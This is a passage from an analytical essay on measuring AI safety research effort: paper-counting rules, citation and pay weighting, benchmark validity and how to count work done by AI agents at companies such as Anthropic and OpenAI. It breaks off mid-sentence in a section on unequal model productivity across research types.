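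These counts depend on some debatable rules. MATS counts as a paper's host even if only the acknowledgements mention it. The classifier was also designed to be more lenient with non-profit and academic organisations than with companies, so Mila got credit for some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored. The top three organisations have 48, 46 and 42 papers, so slightly different rules could easily change their order.

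Whole counting measures how many papers each organisation contributed to, but the organisations' totals add up to more than the number of papers. Fractional counts add up to the number of papers and are the best of the three for estimating effort. They still treat all authors equally, so a student who spent a year on a paper gets the same credit as a professor who commented on two drafts.

Fractional counting also needs a rule for authors with two employers. Strauss and colleagues gave each author a single affiliation, choosing one of the five companies or six universities in their study whenever possible. So if a professor at one of those universities did all their safety research at a small non-profit, the university would get all the credit for the professor's share of each paper.

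In the data from Strauss and colleagues, fractional counting reduced the universities' safety papers from 795 to 438 and the companies' from 383 to 255. The totals for all papers fell too, so the share about safety barely changed. They report that safety made up 12 percent of the universities' papers and 16 percent of the companies' by fractional counting, and their figures give about 12 and 15 percent by whole counting. The counting method therefore matters a lot when comparing organisations' output, but much less when measuring the share of research that is about safety.

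Duplicate records can inflate any of these counts. Researchers often post a paper online while they wait for a conference to accept it, which is one reason Roytburg and Miller left out such preprints. ETO includes preprints but merges records that match on enough details, such as the title and abstract.

A company can also appear under several names, because ETO doesn't link the parts of an organisation to their parent. For example, it may list Google Research and Google Cloud Services separately. Adding the whole counts for the two would count their joint papers twice.

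### Papers with no known safety organisation behind them

An author's affiliation shows who did the research, and the acknowledgements may show who funded it. For the conference count, researchers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for both. They used a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was credited in 120 papers. The next two philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

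A funding acknowledgement doesn't show how much the funder paid, or whether the money was for that paper. Adding acknowledgement counts to affiliation counts would also count some papers twice, such as a MATS paper with an Open Philanthropy grant.

In 2019, a known safety organisation or funder backed 5 of the 9 safety papers. In 2026, such groups backed 150 of 954, or 16 percent. The number of papers without such backing rose from 4 to 804.

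The researchers who made the count interpret it as a sign that safety has become an ordinary topic in machine learning, with most of its growth coming from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. If they are right, a list of staff at safety organisations will miss most of the people who write safety papers, which was the main objection to Stephen McAleese's estimate of the field's size.

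Alternatively, the measure may have changed more than the field. The list of organisations may be missing new ones, and the search covered only each paper's first page and the start of its acknowledgements. Some newer papers may also use the language of safety but have little to do with alignment.

Gaps in the search can't explain the whole fall. The researchers who ran it estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations, and correcting for that raises the 2026 share only from 16 to 17 percent. They would have had to miss about 380 papers for the share to have stayed at its 2019 level of five-ninths. The 2019 share is uncertain because it is based on nine papers, but counting one or two of them differently would still leave a large drop.

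The point about language is harder to dismiss. Silva and Oduro found that research on understanding models fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while topics such as attacks, safeguards and alignment training rose from 18 to 60 percent. Some of that growing work is alignment research, but much of it aims to stop people from misusing chatbots, which many researchers would study even if they weren't concerned about a system's own aims. So outsiders are probably doing much more safety research than before, but a smaller share of it may be about alignment.

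### What companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covered 86 Anthropic blog posts, 59 OpenAI blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A language model estimated from each title alone whether the work was about safety, and a trend was then fitted for each company. The safety share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, though the index only included DeepMind publications from 2023 onwards.

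The three companies' figures aren't directly comparable. They mix posts on the front page of a company's website with entries in an index of papers, and OpenAI seems to be more selective about what it posts than Anthropic is. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with language models, which lowers its safety share. One reader argued that the useful figure would be safety's share of research on the most advanced language models, and that companies publish too little of this research for outsiders to calculate it.

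Another reader noticed that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis had missed. This could explain some of Anthropic's apparent decline, especially if the company has moved more posts there over time. The analyst agreed that a second version should include the blog.

Strauss and colleagues had to work around similar gaps. Their main source, the open database OpenAlex, contained no Anthropic papers, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites. They didn't do the same for Meta, so they probably underestimate its output. Their dataset also seems to lack the final version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which helped make alignment research well known, though it includes an earlier version under another title.

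The fractional totals for January 2020 to March 2025 are 969 papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. These totals are not good measures of the size of each company's research programme, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less.

The companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues define safety broadly, including harm from products already in use, but they found little company research on those harms. They suspect companies have commercial reasons not to publish findings that could hurt their products. If so, a company's papers are a biased sample of its safety research as well as of its research in general.

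### Research that the counts miss

The share of a company's papers that are about safety depends on what the company keeps secret. Suppose it has 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 18 of the others. Safety then makes up 31 percent of its papers. If it publishes only 9 of the capabilities projects instead, that share rises to 47 percent, although safety is still 10 percent of its projects.

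Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. They cite reports that it was holding research back for competitive reasons, which may explain the drop. But output also fell at Microsoft and several universities, so the database may not yet include all recent papers.

Safety made up 16 percent of the five companies' papers, but only 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in July 2026. The two figures have different definitions and dates, and safety research needs less compute. Secrecy could also explain part of the gap, because companies have more reason to publish safety research than methods that give them an advantage over rivals.

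Conference counts miss a different part of the field, because a lot of alignment research appears only as preprints, workshop papers, reports or blog posts. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, only 9 were about controlling systems that might be misaligned. Silva and Oduro found 2 papers on this topic. Yet Redwood Research, which specialises in it, is due to get more than $70 million. A funder who looked only at conference papers would underestimate how many people work on it.

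Counts of English-language papers also miss research published in other languages. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* used ETO's data for 2017 to 2021 to report that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers and 1 percent of Chinese ones. ETO's safety figures leave out articles published only in Chinese, and ETO has since lost access to many Chinese journals.

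The missing journals certainly lower the count of Chinese safety papers, but they lower safety's share of Chinese AI papers only if Chinese researchers are more likely to publish in Chinese when they work on safety than when they work on other AI topics. Toner and Acharya searched a database that still included a large Chinese collection, using Chinese translations of their keywords, and found no further safety clusters. This suggests that Chinese safety research either appeared in English or cited enough English papers to join the same clusters, but the search was informal and came before the recent rapid growth.

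## Weighting research for quality

An unweighted count treats a paper that changes how companies train their models the same as one nobody reads, and a new trainee the same as a researcher with ten years' experience. Weights can correct for these differences, but the weighted count may then measure something other than effort.

Effort is what people gave up to do the work. An experienced researcher could usually do more elsewhere than a beginner, so weighting by skill fits that definition. Influence, rigour and usefulness depend on how the research turned out, so weighting by them would count the effort behind a failed project as almost nothing. Weighting by results might help a funder choose between research groups, but it wouldn't show how many people already work on a topic.

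### Dividing spending by pay

Economists have a standard way to weight researchers by skill. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, wanted to know how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. For many industries they had figures for spending but not for staff, so they converted one into the other:

effective researchers = research spending / annual wage of skilled workers

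In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an essay published by the OECD, Clancy describes an industry that spends $20 million on research when scientists earn $20,000 a year, and $80 million when they earn $80,000. Its spending quadruples, but dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers both times. Using this method, Bloom and his co-authors found that the research effort behind the regular doubling of computer chip density had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s.

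Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided research spending by a single wage, the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Using the same wage for everyone deliberately gives well-paid researchers more weight. In the working-paper version (2017), they explain that if employers hire the best researchers first, later recruits will be less talented and earn less, so they will add less to the total than they would to a headcount.

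This works when pay reflects skill. AI companies also pay for scarcity, because they compete for the same few thousand people, and they pay largely in shares. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million in stock-based pay in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited in February by Fortune (2026). Hale (2026) puts Anthropic's cost per employee above $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. Yet in August Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to Fortune (2026).

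Suppose an AI company and a non-profit each spend $20 million a year on pay for alignment researchers:

| | AI company | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on pay | $20 million | $20 million |
| Pay per researcher | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Effective researchers at a common wage of $200,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Researchers at the organisation's own rate of pay | 20 | 100 |

Measured by spending, the two organisations make the same effort, but the non-profit has five times as many researchers. Dividing both amounts by the common wage doesn't correct this, because the results are still equal. Dividing each organisation's spending by its own average pay gives the actual number of people.

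The common wage would be right if each of the company's researchers did the work of five at the non-profit. Some of them may be that much better, but the gap in pay is poor evidence of it. If a company pays each researcher $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares, and gives the same number of shares after the price doubles, its cost per researcher rises from $1 million to $1.6 million even though the researchers are no more skilled.

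People also accept lower pay to work on something they care about. A researcher who turns down $1 million from an AI company to earn $200,000 at a non-profit gives up a million-dollar job, and so does a colleague who joins the company for the same $1 million but works on alignment instead of products. If effort is what people give up, researchers should be weighted by what they could earn elsewhere, but payroll data don't include that figure.

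A compromise is to give pay only part of its full weight:

weight = (pay / base pay)^k

If k is 0, everyone counts equally, and if k is 1, the weights are proportional to pay. With base pay of $200,000, the company's 20 researchers count as 20 when k is 0, about 45 when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 1. Nobody has measured k for alignment research, so the formula is mostly useful for showing how much a total depends on k.

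Compute also complicates this measure. Research spending includes equipment and materials, so, as Clancy points out, the effective number of researchers is the number the money could have hired, not the number at work. If the company in the example also spent $30 million on compute, it would have 250 effective researchers at the common wage, although it still employs 20. This matters little for comparisons over time in an industry where pay and equipment keep roughly the same shares of spending. But compute's share has been rising quickly at AI companies, so it's better to divide only total pay by the common wage and report compute separately.

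Bloom and his co-authors also tested a correction for duplicated work, in which research output rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75. Doubling the researchers then raises output by only 68 percent. This correction may well suit a young field where many newcomers pick the same topics, but it applies to results rather than effort, because two teams that unknowingly run the same experiment have both done the work.

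### Citations and expert grades

The usual weight for a paper is the number of later papers that cite it. Raw counts favour older papers and fields with long reference lists, so bibliometricians compare each paper with others of the same field and year. If paper i has cᵢ citations, and the average paper of its field and year has eᵢ, then the field-normalised citation score of a group with n papers is:

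score = (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ) / n

A score of 1 is average for the fields in which the group publishes, and a score of 2 means twice as many citations as expected.

The result depends on which field each paper is assigned to. Suppose an alignment group published three papers in the same year, with 12, 24 and 36 citations. If all three are classified as machine learning, and the average for that field and year is 24, their scores are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the group's mean score is 1. But the paper with 12 citations is about how an AI system should weigh conflicting instructions, and a librarian could reasonably file it under philosophy. If the average for philosophy that year is 4, the paper's score rises to 3 and the group's mean rises to 1.83. Reclassifying one paper therefore makes the group look almost twice as influential as the average, with no change in its papers or citations.

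Much alignment research sits on such borders. Even within AI, the choice of subfield affects a paper's score. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found that computer vision had the greatest academic impact. A paper on fooling image classifiers would therefore probably score lower if it were counted as computer vision than as machine learning.

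One highly cited paper can also distort an average. If nine papers score 0.5 and a tenth scores 40, the group's average is 4.45. A top-percentile share avoids this by measuring the fraction of a group's papers that are among the most cited 10 percent (or 1 percent) of their field and year. In this group, one paper in ten is in the top 10 percent, which is the share expected by chance.

In ETO's data on AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, the American lead over China depends heavily on the choice of indicator. American articles average 48.1 citations and Chinese ones 35.5, a lead of about 35 percent. But about 14 percent of each country's articles are in ETO's set of highly cited articles, which seems to be roughly the top tenth. Most of the American lead in average citations comes from how many citations the top American articles get.

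Weighting by citations would also reorder the organisations. Tsinghua University has 588 articles and Microsoft has 326, but each has about 33,000 total citations. Some differences in citations arise only because newer articles have had less time to be cited. India's articles average only 13 citations, but its annual output grew by 1,481 percent over the period, against 66 percent for the United States, so a much larger share of its articles is recent.

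The main alternative to citations is to have experts read the work. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, panels grade each submitted item for originality, significance and rigour, from unclassified up to four stars. England's funding formula has given four-star work four times the weight of three-star work, and no weight to anything lower. These weights may be a sensible way to reward excellence, but a measure of effort that used them would leave out all the time spent on research rated below three stars.

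Experts can recognise an important paper before anyone has cited it, and can judge a report that no index covers. But their time is expensive, and alignment experts disagree about which research is worth doing. A panel that considers theoretical work essential could give the same year's research a very different total from one that considers it a distraction.

### The Leiden Manifesto

The best-known criticism of these methods is the Leiden Manifesto, which Hicks, Wouters and other researchers who study metrics published in *Nature* in 2015. It sets out ten principles for using metrics in research assessment. They wrote it because they were alarmed that some universities based promotions on citation scores and paid bonuses for articles in prestigious journals.

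Hicks and Wouters give the example of a group of European historians who got a low rating because they wrote books instead of articles in indexed journals. The historians were part of a psychology department, so they were judged by the standards of another field. Hicks and Wouters also object to false precision, such as journal scores with three decimal places, and to measures that favour research published in English.

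They also warn that indicators change behaviour. In the 1990s, Australia based part of universities' funding on how many papers they published, and by 2000 a paper in a refereed journal was worth 800 Australian dollars. Universities published more papers, but the additional ones appeared in less-cited journals. In 2010 the country introduced a more complex system that put more emphasis on quality.

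Hicks and Wouters still see a use for metrics, because expert judgement has biases too and metrics can expose them. They want metrics to support experts, not replace them, and they recommend normalised indicators, preferably based on percentiles. They also favour using several indicators, since a single one invites gaming. Multiplying every paper by its citation score would be the kind of mechanical use that they argue against in the manifesto.

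### Why citations suit alignment badly

Alignment research is young, and citation scores for new papers are unstable. A paper may be expected to get 0.5 citations in its first year, so one citation gives it a score of 2 and none gives it 0. Waiting three years would make the scores more stable, but the field is growing so fast that they would cover only a small part of the current work.

Blog posts and other alignment research left out of conference counts are often missing from citation indexes too. Work missing from the indexes has no citation score, and its citations of other work don't count either. A total weighted by citations would therefore favour researchers who write for conferences over those who publish work of the same quality on an alignment forum.

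Citations within a small community are weak evidence of influence outside it. If 200 researchers each write one paper and cite ten of the others, the average paper has ten citations even if no one else has read any of them. Normalizing citations with alignment as its own field would remove this advantage, but the weights would then be useless for measuring the field's size. The average normalized score in any field is 1 by definition, so 1,000 alignment papers would have a weighted total of 1,000, and the weights would only move credit between alignment groups.

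Comparing alignment with machine learning as a whole would change the total in a misleading way. Many researchers cite work on human feedback because it helps them build better products, and a citation doesn't record the reason. Mixed-purpose work would then often get the most weight within alignment research, while a study of deception useful only for safety would get less.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

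Another way to weight research is by how much it improves AI systems' scores on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety tests measure anything other than general ability. They define safetywashing as presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into one capability score for each model. They used the combination that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

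| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safety rules | −31.4% |
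| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

General ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so the benchmarks at the top of the table look much like additional ability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem, which means a company could raise its score on them just by training a larger model.

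The correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 percent, the cutoff below which the researchers called a correlation low, has a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to nearly 70 percent. The models, which included Llama 2 and Mixtral, are also long out of date. Ren and colleagues say that benchmarks need regular reassessment as training methods change, so their numbers are best read as a record of 2024.

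Researchers who use these benchmarks can answer that they compare methods on the same model, which removes the effect of general ability. One measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) correlates at 95.5 percent with accuracy across models, but it can still show which of two methods improves a given model's calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work but think norms about making such comparisons are too weak to last. In earlier research on robustness, later papers dropped a measure that controlled for ability in favour of ones that didn't.

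Good safety research can also use a test of general ability. A team studying oversight may use hard science questions to find out whether a person can get correct answers from a model that knows more than they do. The experiment measures the person's success, not the model's own score on the questions. Ren and colleagues reply that the evaluations then in use didn't separate the two. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, so the correlation can't serve as a quality weight either.

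The paper's explanation of why safetywashing happens may be more useful for measuring effort than the correlations. Companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. An expert panel could also judge work by who produced it, so it should ideally read papers without the authors' names.

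The quality weights would depend heavily on who sat on the panel. Ren and colleagues, for example, conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research on machine learning. Many people in the field would disagree, and some regard that theory as the core of the subject.

### Ten papers and no independent verification

A weight for rigour would depend on how well researchers had supported their claims, whatever the claims were. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for such an assessment and reports a small pilot study from July 2026. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices:

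| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets a standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Meets a standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

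Independent verification could be a replication by another team, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result. When a sample of n papers contains none, the upper end of the interval that Navaie used is:

upper bound = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For ten papers, this is 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8 percent. Navaie concludes that verification can't be common in alignment research.

Finding no independent verification in ten papers makes it very unlikely that half of all alignment papers have it, since a random sample of ten would then contain none only about once in a thousand tries. But ten papers are too few to show whether verification is rare or just fairly unusual. If one paper in ten had it, a sample of ten would still contain none about 35 percent of the time, and if one in five had it, about 11 percent of the time. If the full study, which will cover at least 30 papers, also finds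 none in 30, the upper bound on the share of papers with verification would fall to about 11 percent.

Those figures account only for chance variation. Navaie coded the papers alone and fixed the number from each of four areas in advance, so the mix may not match the field's. A paper also can't cite a replication that another team does after it is published. The pilot had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that alignment research is less rigorous than other AI research, where independent replication is also uncommon.

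The pilot shows why a rigour weight would be hard to apply. Four of the ten papers reported worst-case results, and all four were about red-teaming or robustness, where attacking a system is the subject of the research. The other six, on human feedback or interpretability, reported none. Weighting by worst-case results would therefore mostly favour some topics over others. Weighting by independent verification would have given all ten papers a weight of zero.

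Navaie also scored eight influential papers on the eight principles, from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met). Independent verification has average scores of 0.75 to 1 in three of the four areas in the article's table, so partial efforts at verification were fairly common. The article's text, however, describes verification as near zero in every area. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with Navaie on 83 percent of the scores. Navaie cautions that the scores record visible practices, which may not match the quality of the research.

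### Which weights are defensible

The most defensible way to weight people's work is roughly, by experience. A count could list senior researchers, junior researchers and trainees separately and let readers decide how much weight to give each group. This requires no assumption about pay, and most employers could supply the numbers. The count should list the work of AI agents separately, because neither pay nor seniority applies to it.

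When the data is on money, dividing each organisation's pay bill by its own average pay is sound, because it only recovers the number of people. Weighting those people by pay is reasonable as a test of how much the total could change, with k set at 0, 0.5 and 1.

For papers, a top-10-percent share can help describe which groups are influential, at least for work that is a few years old, but it shouldn't be used to multiply the count. Expert reading is better suited to a yes-or-no decision about whether a paper is serious alignment research. If experts read a random sample of 200 papers and rejected 50, an estimate could reduce the total by a quarter, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. This removes work that was merely relabelled as alignment, without assuming that better papers took more effort.

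Any weighted figure should appear beside the unweighted one, because otherwise readers can't tell a change in effort from a change in the weights. If the number of alignment researchers at a company grows by 10 percent while their average pay grows by 50 percent, the pay-weighted total rises by 65 percent. A reader who saw only that figure would think the company had expanded its alignment work by almost two-thirds.

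## Counting research done by AI systems

Statistics on research staff are designed for research done by people. The OECD's personnel rules cover employees, contractors, and some students and volunteers, but not AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), so agents' work adds nothing to a company's full-time equivalents (FTEs). The company records the cost of its agents as cloud services if it rents the computing power, or as equipment and electricity if it owns the chips.

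Suppose an alignment team of ten people runs 100 experiments one year and, with the help of AI agents, 400 the next. The team has ten FTEs in both years. Its compute spending rises, but it would also rise if the team ran 100 larger experiments.

A statistician could convert agents' running time into full-time equivalents (FTEs). According to *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. At the August rate, a team of ten would count as 41 FTEs. But running time is a poor measure of work. An agent that got stuck and ran all night would count as more than one person, and a faster model that finished the same tasks in half the time would count as doing half as much work.

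### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In February the share was under 1 percent, according to IT之家. The company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, AI leads when it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of it.

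To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would be a useful check.

A share of tasks can also differ greatly from a share of labour. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, and those would have taken a person two hours each while the other 74 took ten hours each, the tasks it led would make up less than 7 percent of the labour. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to any "fraction of work done by AIs", because having AI changes what work a company does. If staff work 100 hours and agents do extra checks that would have taken staff another 300 hours, AI's share is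 75 percent, even though people do as much as before.

Anthropic published one split between safety and other work. By Soni's account, safety made up 12 percent of the research that AI agents carried out, but only 6 percent of all R&D compute. If both figures are shares of compute and use the same definitions, agents' research took at most half of R&D compute, since otherwise their safety work alone would exceed 6 percent of the total. The gap may mean that safety teams rely on agents more than other teams do, or only that other teams use more of their compute for large training runs.

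OpenAI measures agent use in dollars. In mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 230 working days, that comes to about $550,000, which is more than the base salaries Anthropic was advertising for staff software engineers.

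The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Multiplying the median by the number of staff would greatly understate total use, because the heaviest users account for so much of it. The August figures imply an average of at least $940 a day:

0.1 × 7,000 + 0.4 × 600 = 940

OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Under the OECD's rules, it would report what the chips and electricity cost, which is probably less.

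OpenAI's September figures don't separate safety research from capabilities research. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for an alignment experiment and code for a more capable model both count as building.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders have had one close look at how much AI speeds up research inside a company. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

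METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. It also tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

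METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

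Readers can examine the benchmark estimate but have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the report's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI were redacted. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below 50 percent, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, which speeds up research too.

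An outside assessor can correct a company's public account, even with redactions. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An assessor can also reject weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

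METR was assessing how fast capabilities were advancing, so its report doesn't show how much AI labour went into alignment. Assessors with similar access could sample agents' logs and check which projects the agents worked on. A company might have less reason to redact a single figure for the share of AI labour spent on safety than details of its training methods, although Chan and colleagues rate data on how companies distribute compute as highly sensitive.

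Multiplying a team's staff by the speed-up from AI would give an uncertain result, because estimates of that speed-up differ widely. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Since coding is only part of the job, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

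Cotra estimates how much research labour would have to speed up to double the pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12.

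An alignment team of 40 people would count as 80 with a factor of two and 400 with a factor of ten. The figure of 400 is hard to interpret because Cotra's factor describes researchers who do everything ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. These estimates also come from work on capabilities. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure, and they recommend that companies track the speedup in safety and capabilities research separately, through staff surveys and tests on research tasks.

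### Money, compute and human hours

AI labour can be counted separately, by the money spent on it, the compute it used or the hours people would have needed for the same tasks. The choice of measure matters most when prices change.

Suppose an alignment team spends $1 million a year on agents. Each task costs $100 and would have taken a person two hours. The price then halves, either because a new model needs half the compute for each task or because compute itself costs half as much:

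| | Before | Model needs half the compute | Compute costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Compute | 400,000 chip-hours | 400,000 chip-hours | 800,000 chip-hours |
| Tasks | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Human hours | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The team gets twice as much done in both cases. Spending doesn't show the change, and compute shows it only if the chips became cheaper. Measured in human hours, the agents' work rises from the equivalent of about 10 full-time people to about 20, assuming a 2,000-hour working year.

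Dividing spending by an index of AI prices would correct the money figure, much as dividing total pay by average pay gives the number of people. If the team still spends $1 million after the index falls from 1 to 0.5, its spending at the old prices rises from $1 million to $2 million. The correction can be very large. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. But much of the progress on benchmarks has come from more expensive models, so a team that always uses the newest model may see its price per task fall slowly or even rise.

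The example also leaves out the cost of people's time. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends dividing the full cost of the work, including human review and retries, by the number of tasks that meet the required standard. If each task takes $100 of AI and $100 of a person's time to check, halving the price of AI lowers the full cost per task from $200 to $150, so the same budget buys only a third more work.

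Human hours are easy to understand but hard to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

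The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how long the task would take without AI. Comparisons with work done without AI are becoming harder to make. In an earlier study, METR (2026) found that more software developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The recorded times were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

Human hours also measure what the agents accomplished more than what the company gave up to run them. An agent that fails at a task may save nobody any time, yet it uses chips that another team could have had. Compute is therefore the best of the three measures of effort, but spending and human hours should be reported alongside it where they exist. If a company's safety share already includes the compute its agents used, the separate line for agents should be a breakdown of that share, because adding it would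 count the same chip-hours twice.

### The capital share

A company that won't publish details about its agents could still show whether it is replacing labour with compute. Chan and colleagues propose a measure they call the capital share:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending) × 100

Total spending includes labour, compute and other costs. A company that spends $20 million on researchers' pay and $30 million on compute has a capital share of 60 percent. If it then spends another $50 million on agents without changing its headcount, the share rises to 80 percent.

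Spending the extra $50 million on one large training run would also raise the share to 80 percent. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the capital share together with a breakdown of compute that separates training from the company's internal use of its models. Prices affect the measure too. If the agents' price halved and the company bought the same amount of work from them, compute would cost $55 million out of a total of $75 million, and the capital share would fall to 73 percent.

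Chan and colleagues expect the measure to be easy to calculate because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, but the result depends on which accounts a company uses. For example, the American company that spent $37 million on an alignment programme spent $6 million of it on rented computing and $12 million on servers. Compute makes up 58 percent of its research spending under the OECD's definition, but 32 percent of the spending that qualifies for the US tax credit, which excludes the servers.

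A company would need to calculate the capital share of its alignment projects separately. If that share stayed flat while the company-wide share rose, agents might be taking on less of the alignment work than of the company's other work. But a team of theorists would have a low capital share even if it used agents every day, because its work needs little compute.

### Unequal results from the same model

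All these measures treat a chip-hour as equally productive whether it goes to safety or capabilities research. But a model could be better at one than the other, in which case equal inputs would produce unequal amounts of research.

Suppose a company gives a model two matched sets of coding tasks and describes one as safety research and the other as capabilities research. The model completes 10 percent of the graded items in the safety set and 16 percent in the capabilities set.

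At those rates, safety research would need 1.6 times as much of the model's labour to complete the same number of items. If the company gave 12 percent of its agents' compute to safety and the gap applied to all their work, safety would account for only about 8 percent of the completed items:

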